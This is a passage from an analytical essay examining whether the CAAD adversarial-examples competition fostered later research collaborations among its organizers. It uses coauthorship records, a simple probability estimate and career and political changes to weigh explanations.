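Kolter, Hendrycks, Croce, Madry, Papernot, Matthias Hein, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr each organized or spoke at at least one of the two 2021 workshops that Zhu's group helped run. None of them appears as a coauthor on Zhu's publication list for the same years, so CAAD's three American directors coauthored with Zhu no more and no less than these colleagues did.

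With numbers this small, the test can detect only a large effect. Suppose each of the three Americans had a 5% chance of writing a paper with Zhu anyway, and that organizing a contest together doubles it to 10%. If the three chances are independent, the probability of no papers at all is

0.95³ ≈ 0.86 without the effect, and 0.90³ ≈ 0.73 with it.

Someone who started at even odds that contests have this effect should drop only to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.86), or about 46%. If the claim were instead that a contest raises each chance to 50%, the probability of no papers would be 0.125, and the same person should drop to about 13%. The 5% is a guess, and because the search has gaps, both drops should be a little smaller. Still, the record is decent evidence against the claim that joint contests reliably produce joint research, and very poor evidence against a modest benefit.

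### Changes of subject, job and politics

The organizers may also have stopped working together for reasons unrelated to how well CAAD went. Kurakin mostly moved to other subjects. Kurakin's works from 2019 and 2020 listed on dblp include several on training classifiers with few labeled examples. Of the 12 listed works that first appeared in 2022 or later, eight are about privacy, mainly how to train models without revealing individual people's data. Kurakin still wrote about adversarial robustness occasionally, most recently in a 2025 conference paper, but with other coauthors.

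Goodfellow left Google for Apple in 2019, within months of CAAD's final. Someone who has just joined a secretive company has less freedom to start projects with a foreign university, regardless of what they think of the people there. If changes like these explain the lack of joint papers, CAAD could have built some trust that nobody had a chance to use afterward.

A political explanation fits Zhu's record badly, even though relations between the United States and China got much worse after 2018. By a rough count, at least two of the 41 preprints dblp lists for Zhu in 2022 had a well-known senior coauthor at an American or European institution, as did at least nine of the 51 in 2025. Seven of those nine had coauthors in the United States, at places such as Nvidia, Stanford and the California Institute of Technology. There is no sign of a collapse, though the size of the increase is uncertain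 because the count surely misses less famous coauthors.

Two of the 2025 preprints have coauthors from Berkeley, the computer scientists Ion Stoica and Joseph Gonzalez. Both are about making video generators run faster, which has no obvious connection to adversarial examples or CAAD. Zhu and Song didn't write a paper together in those years, but these preprints show that there was no general bar on work between Tsinghua and Berkeley.

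Politics could still have mattered for a lasting agreement between Google and KEEN, a Chinese company that specializes in breaking into phones. Two professors can write a paper by email, but such an agreement would have needed approval from lawyers on both sides, and probably from government officials too. There is no sign that anyone at either company proposed one.
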